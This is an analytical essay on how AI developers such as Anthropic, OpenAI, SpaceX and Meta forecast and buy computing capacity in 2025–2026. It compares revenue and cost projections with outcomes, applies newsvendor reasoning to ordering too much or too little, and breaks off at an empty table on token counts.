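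In another experiment, people ordered the wrong amount even though they knew how likely each level of demand was. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, told business students that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. When a unit cost a quarter of its selling price, the best order was 225, but the students ordered roughly 175 on average. When it cost three quarters of its selling price, the best order was 75, but they ordered roughly 135. People seem to order too close to average demand. A developer with high margins would therefore tend to buy too little, and one with low margins too much, even if both judged demand correctly.

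Budgeting can also bias the plan downward if several people are cautious in turn. Suppose a sales team submits its 25th-percentile estimate so that it will probably meet its target. The finance team mistakes that number for the median and plans for the 25th percentile of the outcomes around it. In the example with a median of 100, the company would then plan for 48 units, which is below even the 10th percentile. Each step looks prudent, but nobody chose the total amount of caution. Outsiders rarely see AI developers' internal forecasts, so it is unknown whether this happens at those companies.

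An expected slowdown is the explanation that best fits Amodei's statements. He said he would be "really dumb" to assume that tenfold growth would continue, and even the top of his range for 2026 implied only five- or sixfold growth. Anthropic likewise told investors in its share prospectus to expect slower growth over time. Some slowdown is certain, because growing tenfold a year from $10 billion at the end of 2025 would bring revenue to $100 trillion four years later, close to the output of the world economy. Nobody knows when the slowdown will come. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this to a weak period for Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' and expected growth to pick up again.

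If forecasters expect a slowdown each year, their forecasts will be too low each year until it arrives. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be too low several years in a row. If rapid growth has an even chance of continuing each year, it will continue for three years in a row one time in eight, and all three median forecasts may then look too low. Three such misses are only weak evidence that forecasters expect slowdowns too soon.

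### Pressures to buy more

Customers turned away during a shortage may move to a competitor and stay there, which gives developers a reason to order more. If the lost future sales are worth as much as the immediate lost sale, the best order at a 40% margin rises from 87 units to 133, well above median demand. Patel made a related point that the research benefit of spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion depends on whether a competitor is spending $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain but said the buyer might go bankrupt before benefiting from it.

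Developers also share their losses with others. Broadcom and Google agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses on one set of Anthropic's leases if Anthropic or its data centre operator stopped paying. Both suppliers benefit when customers install more TPUs. Epoch AI explains that without the guarantees, lenders would demand a higher return from a young company. The guarantees encourage larger orders by making compute cheaper for Anthropic and shifting some of the cost of an excessive order onto its suppliers.

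Investors can also reward ambition, so a company that needs to raise billions has reason to present a forecast near the top of its range and to sign contracts that make it look credible. At the DealBook Summit, Amodei accused unnamed companies of "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks, and suggested that some people just like big numbers. Listeners took him to mean OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic with larger commitments. Sources noted that he admitted Anthropic had also made deals in which suppliers invest in their customers, on a smaller scale. A developer may therefore show investors too high a forecast while ordering less compute than it expects to need.

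## Anthropic's growth plans compared with what happened

On 6 May 2026, three months after warning Patel about buying too much compute, Amodei explained to a conference for software developers why Anthropic had too little. He said the company had tried to plan for "a world of 10x growth per year" but had seen 80x, and he blamed this for its "difficulties with compute". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reported that the 80x was the annualized growth of revenue and usage in the first quarter. The headline omits that the figure is annualized. Revenue and usage roughly tripled during the quarter, which would amount to about 80-fold growth if sustained for a year.

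### How large the miss was

An annualized growth rate is what a company would achieve if it repeated one quarter's growth four times. To get back to the quarter, one takes the fourth root:

- Growth of 10x a year is 1.78x a quarter. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the plan implied about $16 billion three months later.
- Growth of 80x a year is 2.99x a quarter, which gives about $27 billion.
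- Anthropic reported a run rate of $30 billion in April.

The forecast ratio after one quarter was therefore about 1.7 using Amodei's growth rate, or 1.9 using the April run rate. VentureBeat described the growth as eight times what Anthropic had forecast. Revenue would have reached eight times the forecast only if the actual and forecast growth rates had both lasted a full year.

OpenAI has argued internally that the $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, because of how Anthropic counts sales made through Amazon and Google. On that count, the figure would be $22 billion, only 1.4 times the planned $16 billion. But if Anthropic counted such sales the same way in December, and they made up the same share of its business, the $9 billion was too high by the same proportion, and adjusting both figures leaves the original ratio unchanged.

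Most of the gap between plan and outcome opened late in the quarter. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $14 billion in February, when tenfold growth would have produced $12 billion to $13 billion. It then rose to $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. Even a planner who checked the numbers every month would have had little warning, and new data centre capacity takes a year or two to arrive.

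Because of that delay, the orders that mattered most for the spring of 2026 probably dated from 2024 or early 2025. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion in December 2024. A forecast of tenfold annual growth from there would have given $10 billion for the end of 2025, slightly more than the actual $9 billion, and about $18 billion for the end of March 2026, which would have been much too low.

### Whether tenfold growth was really the plan

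When Anthropic planned for another year of tenfold growth, it was extending a trend of roughly that rate. According to Parekh, its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, so it grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold.

But Amodei had sounded much less optimistic before the surge. Tenfold growth would have brought the run rate to $90 billion by the end of 2026, far above the range of $20 billion to $50 billion he gave in December. He had also told Patel that Anthropic had not bought enough compute for tenfold growth. So the 10x in his May remark was probably the most growth Anthropic had tried to prepare for, and its central expectation was lower.

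The December range is better evidence than the May remark because Amodei gave it before he knew the outcome. Steady growth towards $20 billion would have put the run rate at $11 billion after one quarter, and steady growth towards $50 billion would have put it at $13.8 billion. The April figure was 2.7 times the first amount and 2.2 times the second. In May the run rate passed $47 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*, which put it near the top of Amodei's range with seven months of the year left.

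Quarterly revenue gives a steadier comparison than run rates. Anthropic's revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 was about $2.05 billion, calculated by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total. The table starts from that figure and compares the revenue that tenfold yearly growth would produce with the revenue in Anthropic's share prospectus. The third-quarter figures are from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The 2026 results are unaudited.

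| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue at 10x a year ($ billion) | Actual revenue ($ billion) | Forecast ratio | Growth over previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 131% |
| Second | 6.5 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 144% |
| Third | 11.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 47% |

The first-quarter ratio is lower than the one from run rates because the surge came near the end of the quarter and had little time to add to revenue. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue matched what tenfold growth would have produced in the third quarter. Its lead then shrank because it grew by less than the 78% a quarter that a tenfold path requires. To finish the year on that path, it needs about $20.5 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, 21% more than in the third.

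### Revenue is a poor measure of compute

Amodei spoke of revenue and usage together, but they can grow at different rates from each other and from compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14.7 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute was four times as high. The gap is wider for inference. Kahn reported that the cost of serving tokens to customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue rose about 1,300%. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers therefore rose about sixfold.

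Higher prices, more efficient software and a shift towards more profitable products could all have contributed. A forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.8 for revenue could therefore have been much closer for compute. Anthropic was rationing use, so the 135% is a lower limit on growth in customers' demand for inference, measured in dollars of cost.

Inference for customers was also a small part of the compute Anthropic bought. Six months of it cost $2.4 billion, while total compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to Forlini. Most of the rest presumably went to research and training. If Anthropic had strictly followed Amodei's rule that research gets only the compute customers don't use, it could have served many more requests by moving chips from research. It evidently kept much of its compute for research even while limiting paying customers, so the shortage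 those customers faced was partly a result of its priorities.

### Limits, outages and a rented data centre

Anthropic rationed Claude by limiting how much subscribers could use it within a five-hour period, and it made these limits stricter at peak hours for the Pro and Max plans. Customers want answers at once, so a developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, even if many of those chips are used for research at night. Stricter limits at peak hours are sensible because they move some requests to quieter times, which reduces the number of chips the developer needs.

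Anthropic acknowledged in April that demand had put "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and had affected reliability and performance, particularly at peak hours. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, complained about tighter limits and worse answers, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Not all of these complaints are evidence of a compute shortage, because Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code to three bugs, the first of which appeared on 4 March.

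In a memo, OpenAI called the shortfall a misstep. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and investors and had committed far more money to compute, so it had good reason to present Anthropic's caution as a mistake.

Anthropic's quickest remedy came from another competitor, SpaceX. On the day of Amodei's remarks, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX had spare chips because its chatbot, Grok, had too few users to need them. Anthropic could also use almost any chips that became available. Tom Brown, one of its founders, later told investors that Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, although each kind needs its own software (transcript in Willison, 2026).

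With the new capacity due within the month, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code and dropped the stricter peak-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers. This is good evidence that a lack of chips had caused those limits. The slowest chips at Colossus 1 are H100s, so the site provides at least 220,000 H100e, or 18% of what Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Doubling a limit takes much less than double the compute, since many subscribers never reach it. Still, if adding about a fifth to its capacity was enough to relax the limits this much, the shortage of compute was probably smaller than the error in the revenue forecast.

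The deal's price was harder to predict than Anthropic's need for computing power. One analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the deal might bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. That estimate was reasonable, because Amodei puts the usual cost at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion to $4.5 billion for 300 megawatts. But the contract SpaceX disclosed later that month was for $15 billion a year. According to inter.capital, an investment site, it also covers chips at a second site, Colossus II, which would explain at least part of the difference.

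### The long-term orders

Anthropic had made two much larger deals in April. Google and Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, agreed to supply 5 GW of capacity. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 GW more, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Together the deals could add about seven times the 1.4 GW that OpenAI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

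None of that capacity could help in the spring. VentureBeat reported that most of the capacity from Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would not be ready until late 2026 or early 2027, and that the 5 GW from Google and Broadcom would begin to arrive in 2027. Anthropic was therefore ordering capacity for demand a year or more away while renting whatever it could find for immediate use. It also kept adding to its short-term supply. Forlini put the deals Anthropic made with SpaceX between May and October at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, compared with about $45 billion for the first contract.

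Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. Early estimates of its total commitments varied. Kahn counted at least $475 billion owed to cloud companies and up to $750 billion including chip leases, while Parekh and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The amended version a week later gave a total of $895.4 billion, which included contracts signed after the end of September. Google's cloud business accounted for $121.3 billion of that, up from $114.5 billion in the first version. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted that the total excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments. Adding them would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

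Forlini reported $417 billion in orders for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, but only $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Converting these sums into gigawatts for each year would be guesswork because the contracts last from one to twenty years.

Anthropic warned investors about the risks of having too little computing power and of committing to too much. It said that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products, might put their own needs first. It also said that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Companies try to list every serious risk in such warnings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence about which error Anthropic considered more likely.

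Six months after running short of compute, Anthropic had placed orders that made sense only if demand kept growing quickly. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace, it would total $67.8 billion in a year, less than the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months under its purchase and lease contracts alone. Anthropic could survive such a year, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion.

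### The slower third quarter

Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.6x a year. That is close to fivefold, the rate at which Amodei had said in February that a developer could go bankrupt if it had bought computing power for tenfold growth.

Anthropic caused some of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Anthropic also acted against distillation, in which rivals train their own models on Claude's answers. According to a Financial Times report that Willison summarized, Anthropic told investors that distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue and that it had cut this back "materially" in the third quarter. If distillation had been 7% of second-quarter revenue and had then stopped completely, excluding it from the second quarter and adding the $600 million back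 to the third would raise the growth rate to about 63%. Even with these generous assumptions, growth is below the 78% a quarter needed for revenue to grow tenfold in a year.

A lack of compute is a less convincing explanation than it would have been in the spring. Anthropic had relaxed its usage limits in May, and its compute spending rose about 77%, from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, much faster than its revenue. Some of the increase reflected higher prices, since half of the bill was for expensive short-term capacity. The alternative explanation is weaker demand. Besides the weak period for Claude models, Mowshowitz mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

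The quarter's results also give some idea of what ordering too little compute cost Anthropic. The company reported an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and attributed it mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. It would have made a profit without the donation charges, so the loss is a poor measure of that cost. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, a drop equal to about $0.7 billion on revenue of $17 billion. If short-term compute cost 50% more than compute under long contracts, the premium was larger, at about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute.

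By Amodei's figures, an idle gigawatt would cost $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion a quarter. The extra cost of buying late was therefore about as much as leaving between a fifth and two thirds of a gigawatt unused. This comparison leaves out what customers who gave up on Claude in the spring would have spent, which nobody outside the company can estimate. Apart from that lost revenue, ordering too little seems to have been an expensive mistake that Anthropic could afford.

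### A leaked forecast

The press reported one of Anthropic's internal projections before the results were known. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million.

The forecast ratio is 1.06 for revenue and 1.74 for profit, but the profit ratio makes the error look larger than it was. Profit is the difference between revenue and costs, which are both much larger, so a small error in either can change it a lot. Projected costs were $10.34 billion and actual costs were $10.58 billion, a ratio of 1.02. Anthropic slightly underestimated both its revenue and its costs. It also told investors that later quarters might be unprofitable because more compute payments were coming due, and the third quarter was unprofitable.

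This forecast was far more accurate than the one for the first quarter, but it was also far easier to make, because Anthropic already had its first-quarter results and the period it was predicting ended within months. Such a short-range forecast can help a company decide how many chips to rent from SpaceX next month, but it is little help in deciding how much data centre space to reserve for 2028.

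### Why the amount of compute is hard to predict

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that the company's compute needs are difficult to predict. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026) relayed the remark from a post on X and treated it as a warning to investors in chips and data centres. But uncertainty makes large errors more likely in both directions, so it is not by itself a reason to expect demand to be lower than planned.

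Anthropic's growth was uncertain partly because it depended on how much more existing customers would use Claude, as well as on how many new ones would sign up. Enterprise customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company put its net revenue retention at about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

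The other is efficiency. In his presentation to investors, Brown described what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, improvements that let it get the same result from fewer chips. With a 4x multiplier, a model that would have taken 100 units of compute to train takes 25, or the company can use all 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Anthropic has to order chips long before it can know which multipliers it will find.

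Errors in forecasting efficiency can offset errors in forecasting demand, or even outweigh them. Suppose a developer expects its customers' work to triple and each chip to do 1.5 times as much of it, so it orders twice as many chips as before. If the work quadruples but each chip does 2.5 times as much, the developer needs only 1.6 times as many. It has underestimated demand by a quarter and still ordered 25% more chips than it needs.

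## Shortfalls and surpluses at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta

Not all of Anthropic's competitors ran short of computing power when it did. When Anthropic limited peak-hour use in the spring of 2026, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios. OpenAI had rushed to buy capacity the year before, and its forecasts have been both too high and too low. SpaceXAI and Meta had chips that they preferred to rent out or sell time on.

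### OpenAI's 2025 budget

OpenAI forecast its 2025 revenue accurately but badly underestimated its costs. Revenue was $13.1 billion, $100 million above its latest forecast and about $400 million above its forecast from early 2025. The cost of running its models quadrupled, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on internal documents obtained by The Information. Demand for ChatGPT and its service for software developers exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice. Its adjusted gross margin was 33%, against a target of 46%.

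The size of the overrun is harder to verify. Suzuki Shoten's blog post *The Existential Crisis of AI Economics*, also citing The Information, gives inference costs of $8.4 billion against a projected $6.6 billion. The research firm Sacra also gives $8.4 billion. The projection is plausible too, since $6.6 billion would have been 52% of the revenue OpenAI expected in early 2025, which fits a target margin of 46%. The forecast ratio is therefore about 1.27.

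That ratio measures spending, and the emergency purchases raised the average price. If a quarter of the computing power cost 50% more than planned, OpenAI used only about 13% more computing power than it had expected. Anthropic had a similar overrun. The Information reported that it expected a 40% margin for 2025, ten percentage points below its earlier goal. That means costs of 60 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 50, compared with 67 cents instead of 54 for OpenAI.

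OpenAI wanted a billion people to use ChatGPT each week by the end of 2025, but it had about 910 million early in 2026. This is weak evidence of an overestimate, because a target is usually more ambitious than a forecast. OpenAI had fewer users than it wanted, almost exactly the revenue it expected and a much larger inference bill, so someone who knew only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

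### Projections and later figures

The table compares OpenAI's reported projections with the latest figure for the same quantity. The ratio is a forecast ratio only where the latest figure is an actual outcome, and elsewhere it measures how much OpenAI revised its projection.

| Date of projection | Quantity | Projection | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Revenue in 2025 | $12.7 billion | $13.1 billion (outcome) | 1.03 |
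| Probably early 2025 | Inference cost in 2025 | $6.6 billion | $8.4 billion (outcome) | 1.27 |
| Early 2025 | Training cost in 2025 | $7 billion | $9 billion (September 2025 estimate) | 1.3 |
| September 2025 | Training cost in 2026 | $19 billion | $32 billion (February 2026 plan) | 1.7 |
| February 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | $35 billion (December 2026 estimate) | 1.17 |
| July 2026 | Revenue in 2026 | $36 billion | $35 billion (December 2026 estimate) | 0.97 |
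| Unknown | Revenue run rate at end of November 2026 | $62 billion | $50 billion (outcome) | 0.8 |
| February 2026 | Compute spending to 2030 | $600 billion | $856 billion (July 2026 plan) | 1.43 |
| By May 2026 | Compute spending in 2026 | $50 billion | Not yet known | – |
| By May 2026 | Capacity in 2027 | "Low double-digit" GW | Not yet known | – |

The leaked projections do not include the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 because they divide costs into training and inference instead. Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 is close to the total of about $46 billion from the other projections: $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training and $14.1 billion in projected inference costs given by Sacra.

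The training figures are weak evidence of whether OpenAI misjudged customer demand. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* put the 2025 training overrun at about $2 billion, and five months later OpenAI had raised its planned training spending for 2026 by $13 billion. Managers may have needed more compute than they expected for the same research, or decided to do more research.

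OpenAI's capacity forecast implies that its growth will slow. Epoch AI calculates that if "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from about 3x. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. It would then need to double its capacity, or slightly more, in 2027 to reach 12 GW.

### Overspending in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly raised its forecast of its 2026 cash burn, the amount by which payments exceed receipts. The forecast was $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion that September and $25 billion in February 2026. By December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

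The February forecast had looked too high at first. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. It would have to burn nearly $14 billion in each of the other three quarters to reach $45 billion.

OpenAI's expected burn rose by a factor of 1.8 between February and December, but its planned spending rose by a factor of about 1.45. In February it expected revenue of $30 billion and burn of $25 billion, so it planned to spend roughly $55 billion. In December it expected revenue of $35 billion and burn of $45 billion, which puts spending at roughly $80 billion. These sums treat revenue as cash received in the same year, which is only approximately true.

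If compute accounted for all of the additional $25 billion, OpenAI would spend $75 billion on it in 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI is also developing its own chip and a consumer device. Forecast revenue rose by only $5 billion, so unexpected sales can't explain most of the extra spending, but higher prices, free users and larger research plans could.

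Projected cash burn can fall even as compute plans grow. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's projected burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from $305 billion to $278 billion, although its compute plans had grown since February. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, attributed this to partners financing much of the construction.

### The supposed cut in long-term commitments

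In November 2025 OpenAI had commitments of up to $1.4 trillion for computing power, which covered eight years according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion through 2030. Because the periods differ, the figures do not show that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half.

Analysts at the bank HSBC had estimated that OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs would be $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, out of total commitments of $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Fortune, 2025). By that estimate, the February target was a cut of about a quarter. OpenAI's internal forecast that month was somewhat higher than the target, at $665 billion for training and running its models, and by July the plan had reached $856 billion. Stan warned that the July total covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.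 Either way, OpenAI seems not to have made a lasting cut.

OpenAI's forecast of its computing spending also rose less the previous winter than it first appeared. Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion through 2030, less than a quarter of the $665 billion forecast in February. But The Decoder described the $150 billion as inference costs alone. Nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion was for training, which leaves about $225 billion for inference, a like-for-like increase of about 50%.

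OpenAI also bought some capacity in case its forecasts were too low. Fortune put OpenAI's planned spending on backup data centre capacity at almost $100 billion, to cover unforeseen demand from future products and research. Anthropic, by contrast, tried to limit its orders to what it could afford in a bad year.

### Shortage and overreach at the same company

An OpenAI spokesman said in November 2025, "Demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today." The emergency purchases that year support this. OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video-generation service, is weaker evidence. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so closing the service freed chips for other work. But a company with plenty of chips might also drop an expensive product that earned too little.

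By late 2026 OpenAI instead had less demand than it had expected. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). This was partly because of the disappointing reception of its latest model. Google's new model was also gaining customers, so some of the missing demand may have gone to Google.

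Revenue for 2026 nevertheless looked likely to exceed the February forecast by about 16%. Sacra gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second, and third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. A fourth quarter at a $50 billion run rate would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion. OpenAI's February forecast was therefore too low, although its forecast later in the year was too high. The February forecast would have mattered more to someone ordering chips for 2026, since the later one came too late to affect most of that year's capacity.

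The slowdown was also smaller than some headlines implied. Press reports in September had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, which Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected to $50 billion. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the $20 billion difference came from accounting, not lost customers.

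### What leaks leave out

Leaked figures often use different definitions. OpenAI's "compute margin", which counts only the cost of running models for paying users, was 70% in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Its adjusted gross margin for that year was 33%. TechSpot reported that the cost of revenue in OpenAI's accounts was $7.5 billion, which implies a margin of 43%. Comparing a target with a result that uses a different definition could make a forecast look badly wrong when it wasn't, or hide a large error.

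Leaked projections are also not a random sample, and probably over-represent large misses. OpenAI's 2025 revenue forecast was accurate to within 1%, but it appeared as a detail in a story about a $111 billion increase in expected cash burn. The people who prepare the projections can also have reasons to make them large. OpenAI made its July presentation for a computing deal, and large plans would have made it look like a more important customer.

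The successive forecasts are also not independent. A company that discovers in September that training costs more than it thought will probably raise its figures for every later year at once, so the five annual increases reflect a single change in its estimate.

### SpaceXAI's mismatched data centres

SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic partly because Grok lacked users, but also because of technical problems. The company had planned to train its best models on three linked sites but ran into network delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 is more than ten miles from the other two sites, and its network equipment was ageing, according to *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

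The mix of chips matters because chips training a large model must repeatedly exchange results before any of them can continue. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, they all have to wait for the slowest. A GB200, which does the work of 2.53 H100s, would then run at about 40% of its full speed alongside H100s. Answering customers' requests requires much less coordination between sites, because different groups of chips can handle different requests. Colossus 1 could therefore be very useful to a company with more customers than it can serve, even if it is a poor addition to SpaceX's training system.

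SpaceX also had financial reasons to rent out computing power. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thought three explanations probably all applied: SpaceX wanted rental income before selling shares to the public, other developers were short of compute, and SpaceX was unusually good at building data centres. All three could be true even if SpaceX had not overestimated demand for Grok, although it may have done so.

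By November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips, and he sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator. SpaceX may have had more valuable uses for the chips, and so may OpenAI when it closed Sora. That closure looks like a sign of a shortage, but SpaceX made a similar choice while renting chips to its competitors.

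High rents can thus create what looks like a surplus. A project that is worth running when a chip costs $3 an hour may not be worth running when a competitor will pay $10 an hour for that chip. The company then has chips to rent out even if it correctly forecast its own needs at the old price. SpaceX evidently did not see all its spare chips as a permanent surplus, since it was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, and Musk said it might need the capacity rented to Anthropic back if compute became very scarce.

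### Meta buys and sells at once

Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, first reported on 1 July 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell excess AI capacity (The Next Web, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, 2026). Meta was considering selling either raw computing power or access to models running on its machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. Meta had also agreed to pay smaller cloud companies about $48 billion for capacity.

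Meta still planned to expand. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026) put its planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $145 billion, and Meta planned to have tens of gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) interpreted the plan to offer infrastructure services as a sign that too few people were using Meta's models. That is a reasonable guess, but companies can also have spare capacity because data centres open in large blocks. A company that needs another gigawatt every year and opens a 2 GW site every two years will have a spare gigawatt for a year, even with a perfect forecast.

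In May Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that outside companies asked almost every week to buy compute from Meta for more than it had paid, TechRadar reported. If Meta could resell its spare capacity at a premium, the newsvendor rule would favour buying more than it expected to need. Meta would still be betting that the premium would last until the new data centres opened.

### When customers choose a different developer

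Each developer has to forecast both the total demand for AI and its own share. Suppose two developers each order 100 units of compute because they expect to split a market of 200 equally. Total demand turns out to be 200, but one developer's customers want 150 units and the other's want 50. The forecast ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and the first developer is 50 units short even though the combined forecast was correct. It can rent the second developer's spare units, as Anthropic rented compute from SpaceX.

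Suppose two developers each order 100 units of computing power, but customers need 180 from the first and 60 from the second. The first is 80 units short and the second has only 40 to spare, so even after the second rents those out, the first is still short by 40, the amount by which total orders fell below total demand. A shortage at one developer is therefore weak evidence that the industry ordered too little, unless it persists after others have rented out their spare chips. Competition can also push total orders too high. If three developers each expect 40% of the market, they will together order 120% of what customers need, even if all three know the market's size.

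OpenAI made errors in both directions, and SpaceX and Meta had capacity they didn't want to use themselves, so these cases don't fit the claim that all developers underestimate their need for compute. Neither SpaceX nor Meta has published a forecast of its own use, so outsiders can't calculate a ratio for them. It is much more plausible that developers together ordered too little compute for early 2026, since rental prices rose by about 30%, Anthropic paid a high price for SpaceX's chips, and other buyers offered Meta a premium.

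That autumn, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), citing The Information. New American export rules had left more chips available in the United States, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced orders. These causes can produce spare chips even if demand for AI models has not fallen. But The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also cites brokers who saw start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers, which suggests that some smaller developers had ordered too much.

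SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–$12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, according to Parekh. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips amounted to only about 4% of the capacity Epoch AI estimated Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A company may also return old chips while its demand is rising if newer ones do the work more cheaply. Rents for the B200, one of the Blackwell chips, were still 48% above their late-August level, according to Parekh's figures, and Musk said prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising.

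## What makes usage grow

A developer that knew exactly how many customers it would win would still have to estimate how much computing power each of them would use. The compute needed for inference is the product of four quantities:

users × requests per user × tokens per request × computation per token.

Because these quantities multiply, their growth does too. Suppose that in one year the number of users grows 1.5x, requests per user grow 2x, and tokens per request grow 3.3x. Total tokens then grow about 10x. If better models and software cut the computation per token to a third that year, inference compute grows only 3.3x.

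Forecasting errors multiply in the same way. A planner who expects 80% of the actual multiple for each of the first three quantities will expect about half as many tokens as customers use, which gives a forecast ratio (actual use divided by forecast use) of 1.95.

### What token counts include

Companies publish total token counts more often than the separate factors. One of the two counts Google publishes covers all its products, including the AI summaries in its search results. It rose from 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 to 1,300 trillion that October, according to The Decoder. By May 2026 Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 3,100 trillion a month, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

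Google's other count covers only its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. That count rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

The table converts these and other counts to monthly figures. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the world total.

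| Count | Date | Trillion tokens a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
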